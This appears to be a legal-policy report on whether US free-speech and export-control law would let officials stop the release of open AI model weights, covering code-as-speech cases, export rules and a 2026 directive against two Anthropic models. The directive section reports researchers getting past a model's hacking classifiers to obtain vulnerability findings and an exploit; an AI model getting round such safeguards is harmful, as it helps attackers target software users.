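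The panel expressed no opinion on whether object code was speech, because nobody had given it evidence about how people used object code to express ideas. Mark and Scher are wrong to write that it denied object code that status. In any case, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing, and the full court never ruled.

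The Bernstein opinion still has many supporters. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) traces Silicon Valley's slogan "code is speech" to the opinion and argues that the slogan goes far beyond what the judges said. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines are all headquartered in the Ninth Circuit. If one of them sued there, it could cite Bernstein, but the judge would not have to follow it.

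In Junger, the Sixth Circuit went further and did not ask how anyone actually used the code. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that the same reasoning would protect almost any object. In his example, as Rozenshtein recounts it, the best way to explain how a new padlock works is to hand someone the padlock, but that does not make the padlock speech.

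In Corley, the Second Circuit considered who receives code when deciding whether it is speech. It held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech, and that a program sold to an ordinary user may not be. But it presumed that both source and object code are speech when one programmer sends them to another. The court still ruled against the website that had posted the DVD program, because the copyright law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, and Congress could restrict that ability even though the code also conveyed ideas.

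### Printable guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, began publishing files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, in May 2013. Within days the State Department demanded that the company take them down while officials decided whether arms export rules applied. The company complied, but by then people had reportedly downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

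The company sued in 2015 and asked the courts to suspend the State Department's restrictions while the case went on. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, refused in 2016 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that files published during the case would stay on the internet forever even if the company later lost, whereas waiting would only delay publication if it won. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech.

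The Fifth Circuit treated the permanence of an upload as a reason not to suspend a ban, and that reasoning would help a government trying to stop a weight release. Another court could weigh the interests differently, because judges usually regard even a short loss of free speech as serious harm.

The Trump administration settled the case in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish the files. They went back online in late July, but on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. New Jersey's attorney general had also threatened to sue, and the company took the files down again. From August to November it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers.

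Defense Distributed resumed distributing its printed-gun files online in 2020, as Krause recounts. It now screens visitors and excludes people outside the United States and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. After more than a decade of official pressure, the files are still available to most Americans.

The company challenged New Jersey's law and lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026. The court accepted that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but held that it does not protect purely functional code "with no actual or intended expressive use" and that whoever claims protection must show an expressive use. The company had declined the trial judge's invitation to add facts about how people used its files, so the appeals court upheld the dismissal without deciding whether the law was a prior restraint.

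*In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from the gun-control group Everytown Law, presented the ruling as confirmation that states may restrict such files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. Bloomberg Law's reading is closer to what the judges wrote, and a company with better evidence could still win.

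The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). On 10 August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to hear it. New Jersey had chosen not to respond, but the justices told it to do so by 26 October (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). A single justice can request a response, so the request is only a modest sign of interest. No decision on whether to hear the case is publicly known.

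The petitioners ask whether the First Amendment covers code because it communicates something, "without more", or only if it shows further signs of expressiveness. If the justices took the case and answered, they would nearly settle how lower courts should treat model weights.

### Are model weights speech?

Rozenshtein thinks model weights are not speech. Anyone who knows a little Python can read a small model's source code, but even an expert learns nothing from reading its weights, which are a long list of numbers. People share the list so that computers can run the model. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 Lawfare article by Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, adds that no human writes the weights, since a training process produces them. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) similarly classifies sharing weights as conduct.

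The Third Circuit's ruling supports this view. Most people who download a model want to use it, so a developer would have trouble showing that a ban mainly burdened expression. Corley is harder to reconcile with this view. Object code, like weights, is nearly unreadable, yet the Second Circuit presumed that it was speech between programmers, and developers publish weights largely for other developers. Rozenshtein wrote that courts had avoided protecting object code, but Krause reads Corley as setting aside the distinction between object and source code.

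A developer could also offer the kind of evidence that persuaded the Bernstein panel. Researchers download weights to study how models work, repeat experiments and check a company's claims. These are scientific uses, even if nobody reads the individual numbers. A judge might respond that the government could let approved researchers have the weights and still forbid a public release.

Rozenshtein accepts some exceptions. People may have a right to use AI models, much as the government could not ban a video game just because its object code is not itself speech. Rozenshtein answers that most people use hosted models and do not need the weights. That answer works less well for a hospital that must keep patient data on its own machines, or for a small developer that cannot afford to host its model. If a developer published weights as a protest against AI regulation, the First Amendment would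 apply, though the government could still win.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes nearly the opposite position, concluding that language models deserve the same protection as other compilations of speech. Paradis separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. A language model's weights represent an enormous collection of human writing, and its developers choose what goes into the collection and how much each part counts. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated the selection of other people's speech as expression, even when a company uses algorithms to do it.

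On this view, weights can be protected speech even though nobody can read them. A digital photograph is also a string of numbers until software decodes it, and instrumental music has no literal meaning, but both are protected. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's, so its weights carry a point of view.

The photograph comparison has a weakness, because software turns the file back into the picture the photographer chose, whereas a language model writes things its developers never saw and may disagree with. Salib and Rozenshtein rely heavily on this difference. The code cases also don't help Paradis on the level of protection. In both Junger and Corley, the judges chose intermediate scrutiny for source code that programmers could read, so it would be odd to give stronger protection to weights, which they can't read.

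Paradis's argument is strongest against a law that targets a model's opinions. China's content tests require developers to train political limits into their weights, and a similar American rule would be censorship under almost any theory of free speech. Even Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. The argument is weaker against a ban on models that can help design a pathogen, because such a ban doesn't target opinions.

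Others defend AI companies' speech without relying on the weights. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive a model's output, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. Salib replies that the output is nobody's protected speech, because neither the developer nor the user decided what the model would write. Salib would still give the output some protection, because people have an interest in reading it and in using AI to produce their own speech.

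Mark and Scher take a position in between. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architects express ideas in its appearance but not in its lift shafts. Their prediction about weights rests partly on a misreading of Bernstein, though the Third Circuit's later ruling gives it better support. They also advise lawmakers to assume that courts will protect AI models strongly, since a law drafted that way would survive even if their prediction is wrong.

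Vagle similarly advises that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. This is the safest of these positions for a lawmaker because it works under Bernstein, Corley and the Third Circuit's test. However, it makes the process slower and more generous than the government might need.

### A release threshold in court

Suppose Congress passed a law forbidding anyone to publish the weights of a model that, in a government test, gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen that could kill thousands of people. The developer could still offer a hosted version with safeguards and publish its research. The law's chances would depend on the level of scrutiny, meaning how much a court requires the government to prove:

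| How the court treats the ban | What the government must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A rule about products, not speech | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim | Upheld |
| A rule about what code does (intermediate scrutiny) | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and no much broader restriction than the aim requires | Probably upheld |
| A rule about the content of speech (strict scrutiny) | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule | Uncertain |
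| A classic prior restraint | Near-certain, immediate and irreparable harm | Probably struck down |

Intermediate scrutiny is the most likely test if the court follows Junger or Corley. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein applied it to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models either certify that they had reasonably excluded extreme dangers or adopt strict precautions. Open-weight developers could not have adopted those precautions, so the bill would have stopped some releases. They thought the bill should survive because it restricted weights for what they could do and because preventing mass deaths is plainly important. They also thought it would have failed if officials had rejected certifications without reading them or set standards nobody could meet. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court tested it.

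Even under this test, the government would have to show that the danger was real and that the ban would reduce it. Foreign models make the second point hard to prove. If people could already download an equally dangerous Chinese model, the developer would argue that the ban burdened its speech and protected nobody. Officials would have a much better case against the first open model with a new capability. They could also argue that a later model with the same capability would make misuse easier, for example because it ran on cheaper hardware.

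A court would apply strict scrutiny if it found that the law restricted speech because of its content. Mark and Scher think this possible, since a safety test assesses a model by the text it produces about a particular subject. The law would then fail if it restricted much more speech than necessary, or if it left so much equally dangerous material unregulated that the government's stated aim looked doubtful. A limit based on measured biological capability would be easier to defend than one based on size, such as the 2 trillion parameters in China's draft export list, which would also cover large models that posed no special danger.

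The government's most useful precedent would be Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts, without requiring proof that any group was about to attack. Mark and Scher infer that courts might accept a ban on dangerous weights before anyone has used them to cause harm. The comparison is imperfect because that law covered people who worked directly with known terrorists and did not restrict independent speech, while a developer that posts weights online makes them available to everyone.

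The same threshold would be much harder to defend if no law set it and officials asked a judge to block one company's release. The case would look more like the Pentagon Papers, and officials would need evidence about that particular model. Progressive suggests that a judge might accept such evidence if the model could help kill millions of people, but it is weak support because it is a single 1979 ruling that no higher court reviewed.

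### Safeguards for a licence

The usual model for a lawful licensing system comes from Freedman v. Maryland (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. A Baltimore exhibitor showed one without permission, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the system made it too hard to challenge the censors. The Court required the state to act quickly, to carry the burden of proving that a film was unprotected, and to get a prompt decision from a judge.

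Applied to weights, and combined with the clear standards that Mark and Scher also recommend, a licence might work like this:

1. The law specifies the dangerous capability, the test and the score that a model may not exceed.
2. The developer submits its model, and officials have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to test it.
3. If officials want to refuse permission, they go to court and prove that the model is over the line.
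4. A judge decides within weeks, and the developer keeps the weights private until then.

These safeguards would have answered most of the Ninth Circuit panel's objections to the export rules in Bernstein. They would also probably make the process faster than China's content review.

If an AI agency missed the deadline and the developer could then publish, nobody could take the weights back. Maryland's film board did not have this problem, because a court could still stop a cinema from showing an objectionable film after a few days. Congress might start the clock only after officials had received working weights and enough information to test them, or let a judge grant one short extension. It could not let officials delay indefinitely, because Freedman forbids that.

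Courts might not require the full Freedman procedure. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for large events in parks did not need it, because the city was not judging what people said. The permit system still needed clear standards and a way to challenge refusals in court. The government could argue that a capability test is equally neutral toward content.

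A lighter rule might only require developers to tell officials about a planned release. This would give Washington the advance warning it often lacks, but it raises the separate question of when the government may force companies to disclose information. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California's AI disclosure rules as an early test case.

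Officials would also need authority from Congress. Mark and Scher expect courts to reject a new licensing system that an agency bases on a vague older law, because the Supreme Court now requires clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political importance. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, likewise argues that a series of the Court's rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Congress has not passed a licensing law for weights, so officials who wanted to stop a release now would have to rely on laws written for other purposes, such as export control.

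## The US published-information exemption and the 2025 rule on model weights

Export control is the closest thing the United States has to a working licence system for AI models. Officials can require permission before a technology goes abroad and can quickly add new technologies to the control list. But the rules do not cover technology that is already public, so they give officials little control over open-weight models.

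### How US export control works

Three departments share responsibility for US export controls (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce this power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

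A company that wants to send something abroad has to answer these questions in order:

1. Is the item subject to the regulations? Nearly everything located in the United States or made there is, along with some foreign products that depend on US technology.
2. Is it on the Commerce Control List? Each entry has a code. In 4E091, the former entry for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.
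3. Who will receive it, where, and for what purpose? A listed item needs a licence for the destinations its entry specifies. An unlisted one usually needs none, unless it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company, for example.

An item can therefore be subject to the regulations without needing a licence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* makes explicit. The private weights of most American models are in this position today.

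Emailing a file abroad counts as an export, and showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as one too. Posting weights on a public website would normally count too, but the regulations exempt published material.

### The exemption for published technology

Section 734.3 of the regulations excludes "published" information and software. The August 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified technology or software as published once it "has been made available to the public" with no limits on further dissemination. Examples include libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit.

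For example, the weights of Amazon's Ergo were subject to the regulations before 1 December 2026 because an American company held them. Amazon then posted them on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them and pass them on. Neither of the definition's two exceptions, for certain encryption software and certain gun files, applies to a general language model. The weights therefore became published, and the regulations no longer covered them, even if someone in an embargoed country downloaded them.

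The condition about further dissemination matters for models with custom licences. A licence that requires large companies to pay, or users to display the model's name, still lets people share the file, so the weights probably count as published. A developer that gives weights only to approved researchers and forbids them to share copies has not published the weights. Meta distributed its first Llama model this way in February 2023, and somebody leaked it within about a week.

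### Whether the upload itself needs a licence

The definition covers technology that "has been" made available. The weights are still unpublished when a developer starts uploading them, so a strict reader could argue that the upload is itself an export and that the exemption applies only afterwards.

The bureau has not read its rules that way. In one of the questions and answers it printed alongside the regulations for years, it said that a scientist needed no licence to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal, because the planned publication would make the research public. Under the current definition, an author may also send a manuscript, data set or algorithm to co-authors, editors or conference organisers abroad before publication, if the author intends it to become public. It is less clear that a developer could rely on this to give unreleased weights to a foreign cloud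 company that wants to offer the model on launch day.

An American developer therefore needs no export licence to publish its weights. Even on the strict reading, it would not usually need one now, because no entry on the control list covers them. The position is less certain for a model that the department has named in an export directive, a letter telling one company that it needs a licence. Anthropic received such a letter in June 2026 for two hosted models. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) describes this step as "unprecedented". No court has decided whether a company could avoid the licence requirement in such a letter by publishing the weights.

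### The January 2025 control on closed weights

The Biden administration put model weights on the control list in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly limited exports of advanced chips. It also created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. China's ministries later put the same threshold in their draft. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the US rule.

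The bureau chose training compute because it is a reasonable proxy for a model's capability and because developers know it before training starts, when they set a compute budget. It left smaller models uncontrolled because people around the world already had the weights of similar models.

The entry required a licence for every country. Officials would normally approve applications for 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refuse the rest. A company headquartered in the United States or one of these allies could store the weights in most other countries without a licence if it met security conditions, but not in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

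Suppose an American company had trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model was better than any open one. The rule would have treated its options like this:

| What the company does | Treatment under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Sells a Brazilian firm access through an API | No new restriction |
| Stores the weights in its own data centre in Brazil | No licence, if it meets the security conditions |
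| Sends the weights to the Brazilian firm | Licence needed, and normally refused |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | No licence |

The last two rows look inconsistent, since the Brazilian firm could download the published weights. China's draft has the same apparent inconsistency. The bureau wanted to stop foreign governments and criminals from stealing or diverting weights that their owners wanted to keep private. Companies that have spent heavily on training seldom want to give the weights away, but the rule did not stop those that did from publishing them.

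The bureau deliberately left published weights out of the rule. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest well-known American one, had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 38 per cent of the threshold. The bureau also judged open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers kept their better training methods secret. It thought the benefits of open weights to safety researchers, small companies and makers of translation software outweighed the risks "for now". That wording suggests the bureau thought it had the legal power to require a licence for publication later.

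Two further exclusions made the control on closed models depend on open ones. The first covered closed models weaker than the best open model, because thieves would have no reason to steal them when they could download something better. The second let people train published weights further and keep the result private, provided the extra training stayed within 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the current compute limit, whichever was higher.

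The compute limit was meant to rise as open models improved. If it took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a closed model as good as the best open one, closed models trained with less than that would be exempt from the control, and the allowance for further training would be 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The AI Safety Institute (a government testing body) and the Energy Department were to help calculate the limit.

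The arrangement was flawed because the bureau described the exclusion in terms of how powerful a model was, but the list entry used the number of training operations. A very efficient closed model could therefore have escaped the control while outperforming every open model, and an inefficient one could have stayed under control even though anyone could download a better model.

The comparison with the best open model also made US controls depend on foreign developers, because the entry let that model come from any country. Each time Moonshot or DeepSeek published a stronger model, more American closed weights would have become free to export. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid pointless controls, but it would be self-defeating as a release threshold, because one developer's decision to publish would loosen the limits on everyone else.

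No company ever had to comply with 4E091. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, though people usually date the rescission to that announcement. It was removed on 19 November 2026, when a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips took effect, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the new rule deleted 4E091 and describes the intervening months as legally uncertain.

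The replacement rule has no equivalent control on weights. It restricts the computing power that data centres abroad can supply to companies headquartered in China, which might slow a Chinese developer's next model but does not affect an American developer's decision to publish. This approach fits Khawam's argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that control is lost once weights are public and export rules have to work at other points.

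### Could the Commerce Department narrow the exemption?

Under export law, the Commerce Department could probably restrict the publication of model weights, because the exemption is part of regulations that its Bureau of Industry and Security wrote and can amend. The same part of the regulations states that its provisions describe how far the government has used its legal authority, not the limits of that authority.

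The bureau could also act quickly, because the 2018 act frees it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments. The bureau relied on this when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Cremean expects courts to uphold most export decisions. The developer could still bring a constitutional challenge, and Vagle thinks the outcome would be uncertain.

To control open releases, the bureau would have to add an entry covering model weights to the control list, since a file that is merely subject to the regulations seldom needs a licence. It would also have to add an exception to section 734.7 so that weights covered by the entry remain subject to the regulations after somebody posts them online. The two existing exceptions show what this third one might look like.

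In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to Commerce's control list, but kept export controls on encryption software even when it was published. The stated reason, still in the control list, is that officials restrict such software for its "functional capacity" rather than any information it conveys, and so treat it like a physical product. Commerce could describe model weights in much the same terms.

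The exception did not cover printed books, so in 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code, carried the books abroad and scanned them. Nobody could do that with a large model, because at 1,000 numbers to a page, Kimi K3's weights would fill 2.8 billion pages.

The encryption exception is a precedent for requiring notice of a release, but since the government relaxed it in 2000, it is no longer much of a precedent for stopping one. Today a developer can generally exempt its published source code from the regulations without asking permission. If the code uses non-standard cryptography, the developer must email the government the code's web address or a copy of the code. The matching object code is then exempt as well.

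**Printable gun files.** In January 2020 the bureau added an exception for files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use to make a gun or its frame or receiver. These files stay under export control even when somebody posts them online. This exception is the closer precedent for weights because it is aimed at online posting.

However, it covers only files that are ready to load into a machine, so a book about gunsmithing is unaffected. The file must also produce a particular kind of listed product. A language model, by contrast, can write a poem or help with a pathogen, depending on what the user asks, so the bureau would have to justify controlling many harmless uses along with the dangerous one.

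Opponents delayed the gun rule when a federal judge in Seattle blocked the transfer of the files from State to Commerce on 6 March 2020. An appeals court lifted that order in 2021, holding that Congress had barred this kind of challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) then announced that the transfer had taken effect. The appeals ruling would help the bureau defend a rule on weights against claims that it had followed the wrong procedure, but the court did not decide whether the government may require a licence to publish a file.

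The gun files also show the main weakness of using export law to stop a release. Export law restricts access by foreigners, so Defense Distributed can still supply most Americans by screening its visitors. An AI developer could similarly try to limit downloads of its weights to people in the United States. That might satisfy an export rule, but it would not prevent misuse within the country, and a single user could post the weights anonymously.

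Screening would also end open release as developers now practise it. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* makes this objection and recommends judging the risk of each model instead. The most dangerous models might go only to approved researchers, while anyone could download the rest. An export rule could adopt part of this idea by controlling only models that fail a capability test, but it would still not apply to a purely domestic release.

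If the bureau used the 2018 act's special procedure for emerging technologies, it would have to consider whether other countries were developing the technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would stop the technology from spreading. Cremean concludes from these factors that controls on AI software would have limited benefits. This argument is persuasive for a model like Ergo, which Moonshot had already surpassed, but less so for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability.

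### Other laws that might reach a release

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Presidents use it for most sanctions. But Congress has barred them from using it to regulate, even indirectly, the export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this limit when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

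Nobody has tested whether weights are informational materials. A developer would compare them to the compact discs and photographs that the law lists, and the government would reply that people use weights to run a machine. The developer would have a respectable case, although the law has exceptions for some exports that other rules already control. The developer could also argue that giving a file to everyone is not a dealing with a particular foreign enemy.

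This limit once mattered for ordinary export control too. The older export statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the regulations in force mainly through emergency powers until 2018, when the Export Control Reform Act gave them their own statutory basis. The bureau can now narrow the exemption without relying on the emergency law.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more useful for finding out about a release than for stopping it, because nothing in it clearly allows officials to forbid publication. It lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business and collect information about industries that matter to defence. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including who held the weights, how the company protected them and what safety tests had found. President Trump revoked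 that order on 20 January 2025. A future president could restore the reporting requirement if Congress keeps renewing the act.

Two narrower laws could cover unusual models. The State Department's arms rules, which exempt less public information than Commerce's rules do, might apply to a model built for a weapon system. Officials might also use the Atomic Energy Act, the basis of the Progressive case, to restrict a model that reliably gave out designs for nuclear weapons. Neither law would do much to restrict a general model that was good at hacking or biology.

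State laws have so far required disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report before or when they release a new model. Officials may get no warning, because the report can appear on the day of release, and the law does not let them refuse permission. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law.

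Several federal bills would have gone further, but Congress has enacted none of them. In 2024 a House committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which would have given Commerce explicit power over exports of AI systems. The bill was partly a response to its sponsors' fear that existing law protected open models. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning all AI exports to China and imports from it, including open models, according to Just Security. That September Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers of advanced models take part in Energy Department testing before deploying them.

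### What Congress would have to enact

A law that let officials stop a release by an American developer would have to fill the gaps that export control leaves:

- It would have to regulate publication itself, so that a developer could not release the weights to Americans alone.
- It would need a threshold and a way to apply it, such as a government test for specified dangerous abilities. A compute limit could decide which models have to take the test.
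- Developers would have to notify an agency and keep the weights private until it had decided, with the deadlines and court review that a speech-related licence probably requires.
- The law would have to cover altered versions. Otherwise a company could publish a model that passed the test and then release a small update that restored the dangerous ability.
- It would need penalties suited to a free product. Under the 2018 act, the largest civil fine is a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, and the price of an open-weight model is zero.

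The last point is less serious than it looks because wilful violations of export law are already crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A large company would also fear losing its right to export other products. But a small team that thought its release was lawful might risk a civil fine.

Congress could start with the notice requirement alone, which would be easier to pass and to defend in court. Officials would then have time to persuade the company not to release the weights, but they would still have no general power to stop it.

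### The American and Chinese exclusions compared

China's draft export catalogue excludes technology that has "already entered the public domain", which sounds much like the American definition. The two countries treat old weights alike but new ones differently:

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Are weights that are already public under export control? | No | No |
| Does a new open release need permission? | No | Not now; an automatic licence under the draft |
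| Must the developer tell the government first? | No | Yes, if the model is on the draft list |
| Does sending private weights to one ordinary foreign customer need a licence? | Usually not | Under the draft, yes, if the model is restricted |
| Who can tighten the rules? | The Commerce Department, subject to the courts | The commerce and science ministries |

The difference comes mostly from how officials apply the words. The US bureau treats a technology as outside its control once it is published, while Chinese officials treat an open release as itself an export.

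Washington would therefore have to do more than Beijing to use export law against a new model. The Commerce Department would have to put weights back on its list and write an exception for open releases, and might then have to defend both in court. China's ministries would only have to finish the catalogue and stop granting the automatic licence.

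## The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

The Commerce Department can restrict a technology without first adding it to the control list by sending an individual company an export directive. On 12 June 2026, it sent one to Anthropic about two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. The department withdrew the directive 18 days later, and no court is known to have ruled on it.

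### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released the two products on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, meant for general use, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's classifiers. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A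 senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, including foreign nationals in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Americans could legally have kept using both models, but they lost access because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

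Anthropic thought the danger was small. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. One of them, Kimi K2.7, comes from Moonshot, whose models Commerce cannot switch off. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but the government is not known to have published contrary evidence.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, as Reddie (2026) noted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day.

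Lutnick's final letter listed what Anthropic had agreed to do, according to DW and, in more detail, a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's city government:

- look for security risks in advance and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity involving the models.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it blocks harmless coding requests more often too. It promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and computing power to test them. Commerce gave up a short-lived licence requirement and got a promise of cooperation on later launches.

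### How a directive to one company works

Export lawyers call such a directive an "is informed" letter. Egan writes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issues a public rule. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about its A100 and H100 chips, and general rules followed that October. The Anthropic letter was much broader because it applied to every foreign person.

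The department does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments, and the licence requirement applies as soon as the company is informed. The letter is private, and the public read this one only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it four days later. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not needed review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). State, Defense and Energy do review licence applications, so granting a licence involves more departments than imposing the requirement.

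A company has limited ways to challenge an export order in court. Businesses usually challenge federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary or badly reasoned ones, but the 2018 export control act exempts the department's export decisions from that review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution.

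Anthropic could have made a respectable case that officials exceeded their powers. The letter relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that models with strong hacking abilities pose such a risk, but found no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, as the letter did.

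The other provision, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had completed the interagency and public notice process the act requires before identifying such a technology. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked what evidence the department had and what would make it lift the order.

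Anthropic did not sue. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed a case in Washington on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5. It argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by the export control act and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

### Is using a hosted model an export?

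When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model returns text and the weights stay on the server. US export rules cover sending an item abroad and "deemed exports", the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The Commerce Department treated access to the model as covered by these rules.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that such access is an export. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, treating remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and still has them on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill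 that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that members thought it lacked that power.

The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

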